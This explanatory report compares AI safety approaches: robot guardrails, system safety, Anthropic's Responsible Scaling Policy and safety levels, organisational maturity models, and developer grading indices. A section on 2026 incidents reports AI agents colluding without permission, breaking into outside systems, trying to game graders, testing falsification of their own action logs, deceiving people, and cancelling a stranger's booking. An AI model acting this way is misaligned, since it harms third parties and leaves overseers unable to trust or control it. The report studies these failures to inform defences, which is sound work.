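Robots increasingly rely on foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to recognise objects, plan tasks and sometimes control movement directly. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of safety for such robots. Action safety means respecting physical limits, for instance by avoiding collisions. Decision safety means choosing sensible actions, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety means behaving in ways people find predictable and trustworthy.

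No single mechanism covers all three. A filter that prevents collisions can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model that might detect this can't control the arm quickly enough to prevent a collision.

Kim and colleagues therefore propose a modular safety guardrail, a layer that every plan and command must pass through before it reaches the motors. They define two kinds of modularity:

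- External modularity means that the guardrail is independent of the models it checks. It shares no parameters or training objective with them, and as little training data as possible.
- Internal modularity means that the guardrail consists of separate parts with separate duties, so engineers can test or replace one without retraining the rest.

The guardrail includes a monitor that tracks risk, a decision gate that can reject a plan or ask the user to clarify it, and an action gate that can change or stop a movement. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children might make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. In the proposed design, the monitor sets a zone around the child that the pan must not enter, with a radius of 1 metre instead of the 0.3 metres used to avoid collisions. The decision gate lets the robot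 continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance, and the robot slows down and puts the pan down farther away.

Their main objection to relying on safety inside the model is that alignment training improves typical behaviour but doesn't stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Training data also contain few catastrophes, so the model has few examples of the cases that matter most. And people's requirements change after the robot is in use. A family with a new baby, for example, needs different rules immediately, and engineers can update a small module much faster than they can retrain a large model.

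These are good reasons for a separate layer, but they don't show that it is necessary. Kim and colleagues support their position with hypothetical examples and don't report a trial comparing robots with and without the guardrail. Their case is strongest for the action gate, which can enforce a physical distance regardless of how the robot arrived at its plan. The decision gate may need its own foundation model to judge whether a plan is sensible, which would bring back some of the weaknesses the gate is supposed to catch.

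The benefit of a second layer depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(guardrail misses | model misses).

If the model and the guardrail each miss 1 danger in 100 and their errors are independent, 1 danger in 10,000 gets past both. If the guardrail misses half of the dangers that the model misses, 1 in 200 gets past both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may share training data and design choices, and that independence is hard to ensure. Developers could measure the overlap by testing the guardrail on the cases that the model got wrong.

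Scientist AI does poorly on this test in some of its uses. The Predictor would check its own answers for harm, so an error could affect both the answer and the check. A guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model might share much of its training with the agent it supervises. A Predictor trained from scratch for a different purpose would be more independent, although it would probably read many of the same documents. Bengio and colleagues also want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, so the agent can't easily outwit it. That is another reason to use a large model, and it makes it harder to build the small, separately testable parts that Kim and colleagues recommend.

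### Safety beyond the software

System safety engineers, whose field has studied accidents involving software for decades, would draw the boundary wider still. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, tools, rules and software in which a model operates. On this view, a model on its own can be reliable, meaning that it does its job consistently, but it can't be safe.

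Dobbe draws on the work of safety researcher Nancy Leveson to separate reliability from safety. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority, so reliability isn't enough for safety. It isn't always necessary either. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

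On this view, both designs start in the wrong place. Dobbe would first decide what must not happen in, say, a hospital ward, then work out what this requires of the nurses, the procedures and the model. Measures outside the software, such as staff training or a ban on certain uses, would be part of the design from the start. Dobbe also warns against making users responsible for faults that developers could have foreseen. Dobbe considers "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms, and for many dangerous settings, the best choice may be a simpler system built for one job.

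This is a serious objection to any ladder that rates models by themselves, because a high level would be little evidence that a particular ward is safe. But the properties of models still matter. A developer sells one model to thousands of organisations, and few of them will analyse their whole arrangement as carefully as Dobbe recommends. If the model reliably stops when it appears to have exceeded its authority, all of them benefit, even though system safety shows that this property can't guarantee a safe result.

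### What happened when agents got out

Several incidents reported in 2026 show how these layers fail. Lu and Bengio sort the failures into those of the model and those of the system around it. The table lists the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude agents and three other cases.

| Case | What the agents did | What their surroundings allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of hacking skills | Worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | A gap in the isolation, and early signs that staff didn't connect |
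| Claude tests | Entered three organisations' real systems | An accidental internet connection, and weak security at the targets |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Deceived real people while pursuing a simulated target | Deliberate internet access, with the provider's filters switched off, and late detection |
| Gym booking in Australia | Cancelled a stranger's place to move a user up the waiting list | A booking system that didn't check who was allowed to cancel |

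The OpenAI case was the largest. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was graded so they could make answers obtained by a shortcut look legitimate, but the check they were trying to get past didn't exist. OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised messages in May, but the wider investigation began only on 19 July, after a security monitoring alert.

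The gym case is smaller but in some ways more informative, because it happened in ordinary use. A man asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place in a queue. It removed the person at the front and couldn't restore the booking when he told it to undo this. Either a better model that asked first or a better booking system that refused the removal would have prevented this.

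All four cases are evidence against relying on a single layer. They don't show how often a single layer works, because attempts that a barrier stops rarely make the news. Three of the four also come from security tests, where developers encourage attacks and sometimes remove safeguards. Lu and Bengio recommend the Predictor as one of the layers, but nobody has shown that it would have predicted any of these events.

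The OpenAI case also shows that having several layers isn't enough if one failure can weaken them all. About 7 per cent of the agents that investigators examined had tested, on a small scale, a way to falsify the record of their own actions. A monitor that reads only that record would fail if an agent falsified it. Lu and Bengio suggest a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel and reports separately to people. The agent couldn't write to this monitor and might not be able to detect it.

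### A stage or a permanent part

The best argument for treating external safeguards as an early stage is that many of them make up for faults in the model. If developers can remove the fault, the safeguard only adds delay, blocks harmless requests and gives engineers more software to maintain. Dobbe observes that companies under pressure tend to patch software with another layer when they should revisit the design, so guardrails can postpone better solutions. Developers can also eliminate some hazards completely. A program that can only output the probability of rain needs no barrier to stop it from sending emails. Inherently safer design in chemistry follows the same reasoning. A developer who has removed a hazard shouldn't have to keep the guardrail to earn a higher rating.

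The best argument for external safeguards is that they also address problems that no improvement to the model can remove. Users may misuse an honest Predictor, a child may walk into a robot's path, and a safety rule may change the day after training ends. Even Bengio and colleagues, who go further than most in trying to make the model itself safe, keep a guardrail in their final design. The gym's booking system should check who is allowed to cancel a place even if every AI agent behaves perfectly, because people may also try to cancel places they shouldn't.

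For general-purpose systems that act in the world, the second case is stronger. Developers may be able to remove particular guardrails, but they will probably always need some outside check on the system's actions. A maturity model could therefore allow developers to retire a guardrail once they have evidence that its hazard is gone, and require the remaining guardrails to improve along with the AI model. At higher levels, a guardrail might have to catch a stated share of the dangers that the AI model misses, in tests run by people who built neither the guardrail nor the model.

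## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels: safeguards tied to capability

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from AI. A higher level means a more dangerous model that needs stronger protection, whereas a higher level in R²AI means a safer model. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Some revisions changed what a level means, and one changed what the company promises to do about dangerous models.

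### From viruses to models

Laboratories that handle viruses work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for deadlier viruses. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay by a member of a European working group on AI standards, says that a virus whose dangers are still unknown goes to a laboratory at the strictest level. The essay, written soon after the release of GPT-4, complained that AI did not yet have even a level 1.

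Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on this scheme. In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for a biological weapon that were too unreliable to be useful. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

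The comparison with viruses is imperfect because a high-security laboratory is meant to keep the virus in, while Anthropic sells access to its ASL-3 models. Its safeguards therefore have to let the public use a model while withholding a small part of what it can do.

In October 2024 Anthropic separated dangerous abilities, now described by "Capability Thresholds", from groups of safeguards, now described by ASLs, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Reaching a threshold could trigger a higher deployment standard, which covers how people use the model, or a higher security standard, which covers theft of its weights. Anthropic also had to apply the higher standard if it had not yet established that the model was far enough below the threshold. ASL-2 required training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and protecting the weights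 against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might know a great deal of biology but be poor at running a research project alone, or the reverse, so Anthropic treated each threshold separately.

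### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic began building the ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that needed them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but the company expected that one of its next models might (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 actually needed the stricter protection. TIME reported that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the same day. "Might" was enough under the policy, and the reasoning behind such a rule is simple. If the model is dangerous with probability *q*, the safeguards cost *c*, and they would prevent a loss *L*, then applying them is worthwhile when

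q > c / L.

If the loss is a thousand times the cost of the safeguards, a chance above 1 in 1,000 justifies them. Nobody knows these numbers for a biological attack, but the loss is so large that waiting for certainty would be hard to defend.

Anthropic had described its plans for the deployment safeguards in October 2024. Suppose a stranger posing as a student asks Claude how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The plans had four layers:

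- Access controls adjust the safeguards to the customer, so a vetted research partner may get an answer that a stranger does not.
- Classifiers score the question and then the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway.
- Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards. A cheap model scans them and passes anything suspicious to a better one.
- A rapid-response team retrains the classifiers when somebody finds a new jailbreak, for instance through a programme that pays people to report them.

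For security, Anthropic limited the traffic leaving its systems, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Model weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. Copying one terabyte at 10 megabits per second, for example, would take about nine days.

In May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger was a jailbreak that gave many people access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. That may well be right, but the change slightly weakened the standard just before a model first had to meet it.

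### The end of the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a more conditional one. The right-hand column below includes changes up to version 3.4.

| Part of the policy | Before February 2026 | Since then |
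|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Safety levels | Safeguards for current and future models | A name for current safeguards, such as ASL-3 |
| Plans | Required safeguards for each threshold | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
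| Outside review | Input from external experts | Published review, compulsory in some cases |

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept both the position of the officer responsible for the policy and the channels for staff to report violations.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace one of the world's few leading experts in designing a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises to apply ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

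Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The two promises to delay concern models that cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will also delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against rivals without strong safeguards, where the old pledge would still have applied. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

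The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz also thought little in the new policy was likely to bind Anthropic, and considered its most important parts to be the reports, the Roadmap and the need for senior approval of big advances. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin added that Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework has no binding rules on the internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin's wider criticisms of the company by listing costly decisions it had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model.

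The collective action argument has merit, and a modest pledge that a company would keep may be worth more than an ambitious one it would abandon under pressure. But the old pledge was most useful when competition made it hard to keep. Customers, employees and governments could plan around it, and now they have to predict what Anthropic's leaders will decide at the time.

### What a roadmap commits the company to

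The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect badly on it. Anthropic must maintain the list and report on its progress, and it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

By October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* listed five former goals, four of them as completed. One was to outperform the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme at finding jailbreaks. The company compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions, for each of three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days each time, instead of weeks or months.

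Anthropic also moved one security deadline from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more urgent improvements. The project was to include a small prototype of a highly secure research environment. The company reported that it had largely built the prototype but had not focused on physical security.

The fifth goal, on alignment, was due on 1 October. Anthropic had planned to check its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, and to test its alignment arguments by attacking them thoroughly. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most effective. It had stopped running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which can be a sensible reason to stop. It had also tested its arguments less extensively than planned. This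 was the Roadmap's main goal for the model's own behaviour, and as of 19 October nothing had replaced it.

Outsiders can verify some goals more easily than others. They can read the policy proposals Anthropic promised to publish, but not its internal report on data retention, and they can't repeat the jailbreak comparison without access to the same classifiers. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not assess whether those procedures made its models safer.

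Risk Reports give outsiders more information by describing the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge significant risks from its models even if other companies' models make its own contribution look small. When that comparison is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

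Outside review is required only when a report both covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, although the Trust can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers.

### A threshold that arrived early

The threshold for automated research shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and this seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

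Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective scale by *g* in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by *g*². In Anthropic's example *g* is 9, so the doubled rate would multiply effective scale by 81 in a year, not 18. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold refers to the overall rate of progress. If AI tools doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress would be no faster than before.

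In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. It then gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. That range extends well to either side of the threshold, so two careful assessors could reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

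METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, on 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether any existing model triggers the compulsory review.

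The Roadmap gave early 2027 as the first plausible date for automated research, and Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by then. The threshold was reached in November, but one major safeguard, comprehensive monitoring of the company's own AI development, was not due until 1 January. A missing safeguard would have been a reason to stop under the old policy, but it counts as an unfinished goal under the new one.

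The review also showed the limits of outside checking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could publish its main conclusions but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. The public therefore has a second opinion from people who saw the data, which is much better than relying on the company alone, but can't examine the reasoning behind it.

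In a post at the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post. Neither of Anthropic's delays was a Roadmap goal. They are evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding pledge, but also that it can choose a much shorter delay than it recommends.

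### Why car brakes are easier to rate

Car makers also match safeguards to danger. Under the international standard ISO 26262, they give each electronic system an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A, the least strict, to D. The level depends on three ratings: severity (how bad an accident would be), exposure (how likely a failure is to coincide with a situation in which it causes one) and controllability (how easily the driver could avoid it). The standard uses a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result:

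severity (1–3) + exposure (1–4) + controllability (1–3).

A higher controllability rating means the driver has less chance of avoiding the accident. If the three ratings total 7, the level is A; 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. Total brake failure might score 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 10, or level D. A faulty warning light might score 2, 4 and 1, for a total of 7, or level A. Engineers who disagree about a level can see which rating they disagree about.

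*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* argued that nobody could do this for large language models. Developers don't know everything a model can do, so they can't put a limit on severity. They can't estimate exposure either, because a model has few separate parts whose failures they could trace. Controllability is easier to assess, because developers can check how closely people supervise the system, but the trend was towards less supervision.

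The argument is strongest for a general-purpose model as a whole, because its developer doesn't know all the ways customers will use it. A developer can make progress on a single use. For example, the developer of a chatbot that books hospital appointments could count bookings, sample the errors and measure how often staff correct them.

Deliberate misuse makes exposure even harder to estimate because attackers, unlike icy roads, look for the weakest part of a classifier and can tell others how to exploit it. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations may become common within a day.

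Anthropic's thresholds mostly avoid this problem by concentrating on severity. They are based on what a model could help someone do, and the safeguards are then meant to reduce exposure and improve control. This is reasonable when the other two ratings are unreliable, but it means the level can't take much account of them, so a dangerous ability that people could easily contain counts for about as much as one they couldn't.

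### More protection and more danger

An ASL is useful for checking whether a developer has met its obligations for a given danger. If a model has crossed the weapons threshold, for example, one can check whether the classifiers are running and whether outsiders have tested them with attacks. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines work similarly. Specific requirements make such checks much easier. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it could identify the delay only because the policy set a deadline. The newer policy often calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low instead. Anthropic found lists of controls for future models too rigid, but it admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

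A model's AI Safety Level does not show whether the risk remaining after safeguards has gone up or down. Suppose one model causes 1 unit of harm each time its safeguards fail, and they fail in 10 per cent of attempts. Its successor causes 20 units each time, and its safeguards fail in 1 per cent of attempts. The expected harm per attempt rises from 0.1 to 0.2 units, even though the safeguards fail a tenth as often.

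A higher ASL also does not mean that a model is closer to intrinsic safety. Most of the ASL-3 deployment safeguards are guardrails, which Anthropic can strengthen without changing the model. The policy calls for evidence about the model's own tendencies, such as whether it deceives people, but that evidence does not determine the ASL.

If a developer removed all knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a model, as advocates of filtered training data hope to do, the model would fall below the weapons threshold and need fewer safeguards. That would be progress towards intrinsic safety, but the model would have the same low level as one too weak to help anybody build a weapon.

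## Maturity ratings of AI users, systems and developers

Anthropic decides for itself which AI Safety Level applies to its models. Outsiders can also use rating tools to assess AI companies and products. One tool scores organisations that build or use AI, another scores AI systems, and a third grades the companies that develop the most capable models.

### Scoring a company against NIST's framework

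The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary recommendations for organisations that develop or use AI. The framework includes no method for rating how well an organisation follows it. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a maturity model for rating this. It cites an earlier study of large companies, which found that 76 per cent had made commitments on AI ethics, hired staff for it or promoted it publicly in 2022. Only 9 per cent documented their data and models, and 2 per cent kept a log of incidents.

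The maturity model has about 60 statements in nine topics. Each statement describes something an assessor can look for, such as "We regularly evaluate and document privacy issues related to this AI system." Three topics apply from the planning stage: mapping impacts, documenting requirements, and company culture. Four apply once developers start building: measuring risk, transparency, planning responses, and reducing risk. The last two, release checks and monitoring, apply at deployment. An assessor with little time can score the nine topics instead of every statement.

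For each item, the assessor judges three qualities as low, medium or high:

- Coverage is the share of NIST's recommended activities that the organisation carries out.
- Robustness is how regular, systematic and well funded those activities are, and whether trained people carry them out.
- Input diversity is the range of people, inside and outside the organisation, who contribute.

Low earns 1 point, medium 2 and high 3. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points give 2; 6 or 7 points give 3; 8 points give 4; and 9 points give the top score of 5.

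Dotan and colleagues tried this on one topic, measuring risk, using one public document from each of two companies. OpenAI's was a statement of about 1,200 words from April 2023. It covered only performance and privacy from NIST's list of risks, and gave few details about the company's procedures or whose feedback the company used. It rated low on all three qualities, so OpenAI scored 1. Duolingo's document was an 18-page set of standards for its English test, which uses AI to write questions and mark answers. It covered most of the risks (high) and described procedures in some detail without showing that staff followed them (medium), but it didn't require staff to consult test takers or universities (low). These ratings add up to 6 points, which gave Duolingo a score of 3.

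Two assessors could easily disagree about these scores. OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but Dotan and colleagues gave this little weight because the document didn't explain what the work involved. An assessor who accepted it as evidence of medium robustness would give OpenAI 4 points and a score of 2. Dotan and colleagues expect scores to vary widely and consider some subjectivity unavoidable. They ask assessors to record the evidence for every score so that others can challenge it, and to distinguish a lack of evidence for a practice from evidence that a company doesn't follow it.

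The scores also depend heavily on what a company writes down. Suppose Duolingo had consulted hundreds of test takers for years but left this out of its standards. Adding a few pages about it could raise input diversity from low to high and the score from 3 to 4, without any change to the test. An assessor inside the company could look at what staff do, but would have more reason to be generous.

The maturity model deliberately doesn't score results, so a company can score well for checking its system for bias even if the checks keep finding it. Dotan and colleagues chose this approach partly because the meaning of fairness depends on the setting, and they acknowledge that companies could use a good score for "ethics washing". Averaging the scores separately for each of NIST's four groups of activities (mapping, measuring, managing and governing) gives some protection against this, because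 high scores for governing and low scores for the rest may mean that a company has policies nobody carries out. Dotan and colleagues tested the model in practice runs with start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, but they don't report whether companies with higher scores cause less harm.

### Levels from companies with something to sell

Microsoft, Salesforce, IBM and PwC have also published maturity models that cover AI ethics. Microsoft's model has five stages, called Latent, Emerging, Developing, Realizing and Leading. According to Dotan and colleagues, such models tend to assume a path that suits large corporations. Microsoft's model puts senior management support at the last stage, but in a small company the founder is often the first to care about responsible AI. Salesforce's model starts with written policies, and one start-up worried that it would get no credit for good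 practices it hadn't yet written down.

These companies sell software or advice, so they may gain when customers conclude that their own level is low and that they need help to raise it. Dotan and colleagues also point out that large technology companies lobby over AI regulation while offering their own definitions of good practice. A low rating from a vendor may still be accurate. If only 2 per cent of large companies kept an incident log, most would probably get low ratings from an independent assessor too. A customer who doubts a rating could ask an assessor with nothing to sell to rate the same evidence.

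### Rating a system for one job

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, most of them at the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, proposed *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) to help users trust an AI system as much as it deserves and no more. The model rates a system for a particular task, because an analyst checking whether a country is complying with a nuclear agreement needs better evidence than a curious student, even if both use the same chatbot.

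The model has five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. An expert who knows the system rates each one from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). A system reaches a level only if it meets all of that level's criteria. The following table gives the criteria for safety and security.

| Level | Preventing misuse | Security and privacy |
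|---|---|---|
| 1 | No guardrails | Nobody has considered security |
| 2 | Some guardrails | Third parties run security measures that the user can't check, and they can see what the user types |
| 3 | Guardrails that stop direct and indirect misuse, tested by red teams | Trusted parties run some of the measures, only they can see inputs and answers, and the user knows where the training data came from |
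| 4 | Guardrails that stop even sophisticated misuse, tested by red teams | Trusted parties handle all known threats and deal with new ones, and the user has almost complete control |

Steinmetz and colleagues rated ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, for answering nuclear science questions. They also rated a version of PhaseNet for use on Italian earthquakes. PhaseNet is a neural network that finds the arrival of earthquake waves in recordings from ground sensors.

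| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT did well on general tests, but Steinmetz and colleagues had no systematic results for nuclear science and knew of only one public test in the field, which had 100 questions. ChatGPT's guardrails were good enough to count towards level 3 for safety and security, but it stayed at level 2 because OpenAI kept its training data private, received everything the user typed, and didn't publish detailed results from its red teams.

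PhaseNet got the higher rating for performance characterisation because researchers had measured it on the right kind of data and estimated the uncertainty. It finds about 80 per cent of wave arrivals, give or take 5 percentage points. This dimension measures how well people know a system's performance, so a detector that missed half of all arrivals could reach level 4 if researchers had measured its failures thoroughly enough. Knowing how often a detector misses arrivals doesn't improve it, but it lets a seismologist plan for the misses.

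Steinmetz and colleagues rate how much people have done to establish and protect a system's trustworthiness, so their ratings need to be read alongside the danger of the task. They accept that a low level is the right target for many systems. PhaseNet, which marks waves on a recording, has no guardrails and is at level 1 for safety and security. That doesn't make it more dangerous than ChatGPT, because it offers far fewer opportunities for misuse than a general chatbot.

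Different users could reasonably give the same system different ratings. A student may regard OpenAI as a trusted party, but an analyst with secret documents may not. Ratings can also depend on the assessor's choices. PhaseNet scored 1 for usability, but would have scored 2 if it had been rated through an existing toolbox called SeisBench. Samuel Myren, who helped design the maturity model, had also led the work on this version of PhaseNet. The low ratings show no sign of favouritism, but an independent assessor would still have been better. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are partly subjective. They report no test of whether assessors agree, or of whether people make fewer mistakes with higher-rated systems.

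A better rating in one dimension can come with greater danger. ChatGPT got level 1 for transparency because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private. Publishing them would help researchers understand the model, but it would also let anyone retrain it to ignore its safety training.

### Report cards for developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI developers since 2024. The fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, from Summer 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score from 0 (F) to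 4 (A).

The table lists the domains with Anthropic's grades. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Anthropic, Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | B | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | C+ | B− |
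| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger safeguards | C+ | B− |
| Existential Safety | 4 | A plan for controlling future systems | D | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B− | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of the standing instructions given to a model | A− | B+ |

Anthropic's scores rose in four domains and fell in two. Its overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66, still the highest of any company.

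| Company | Grade, Winter 2025 | Grade, Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

Existential Safety was the weakest domain, with an F for six of the nine companies. Reviewers found no credible plan for controlling much more capable systems, even at the top three companies. They noted that Meta had published a more detailed safety framework. They also noted that xAI had no visible, substantial safety team and that its chatbot Grok had reportedly produced sexual images of children. The first edition, in 2024, rated six companies. Anthropic got a C and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum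 post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute uses their publications and their answers to a 35-question survey, along with journalism and benchmark results from outside groups. It can't verify what companies say, so it has to assume that official reports are true. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and answering is one of the indicators for Information Sharing. xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, didn't answer this time.

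Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator. Suppose a company deserves an A on two of a domain's four indicators and a D on the other two. A reviewer who weights them equally gets 2.5, or C+. One who gives the two Ds three-quarters of the weight gets 1.75, or C−. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagree. Small disagreements can change a company's overall grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute's full report lists its grade as C in the table but C+ in the text. If a domain had five reviewers and one had graded OpenAI a full letter higher, its overall score would have risen by 0.03, enough for a C+.

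### Objections to the grades

A developer could object that reviewers can't see most of its safety work. The Future of Life Institute accepts that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It left out some important subjects, such as investment in protecting model weights, because companies disclose so little about them. But companies can fill in gaps by answering the survey, so the objection is weaker from a company that didn't answer.

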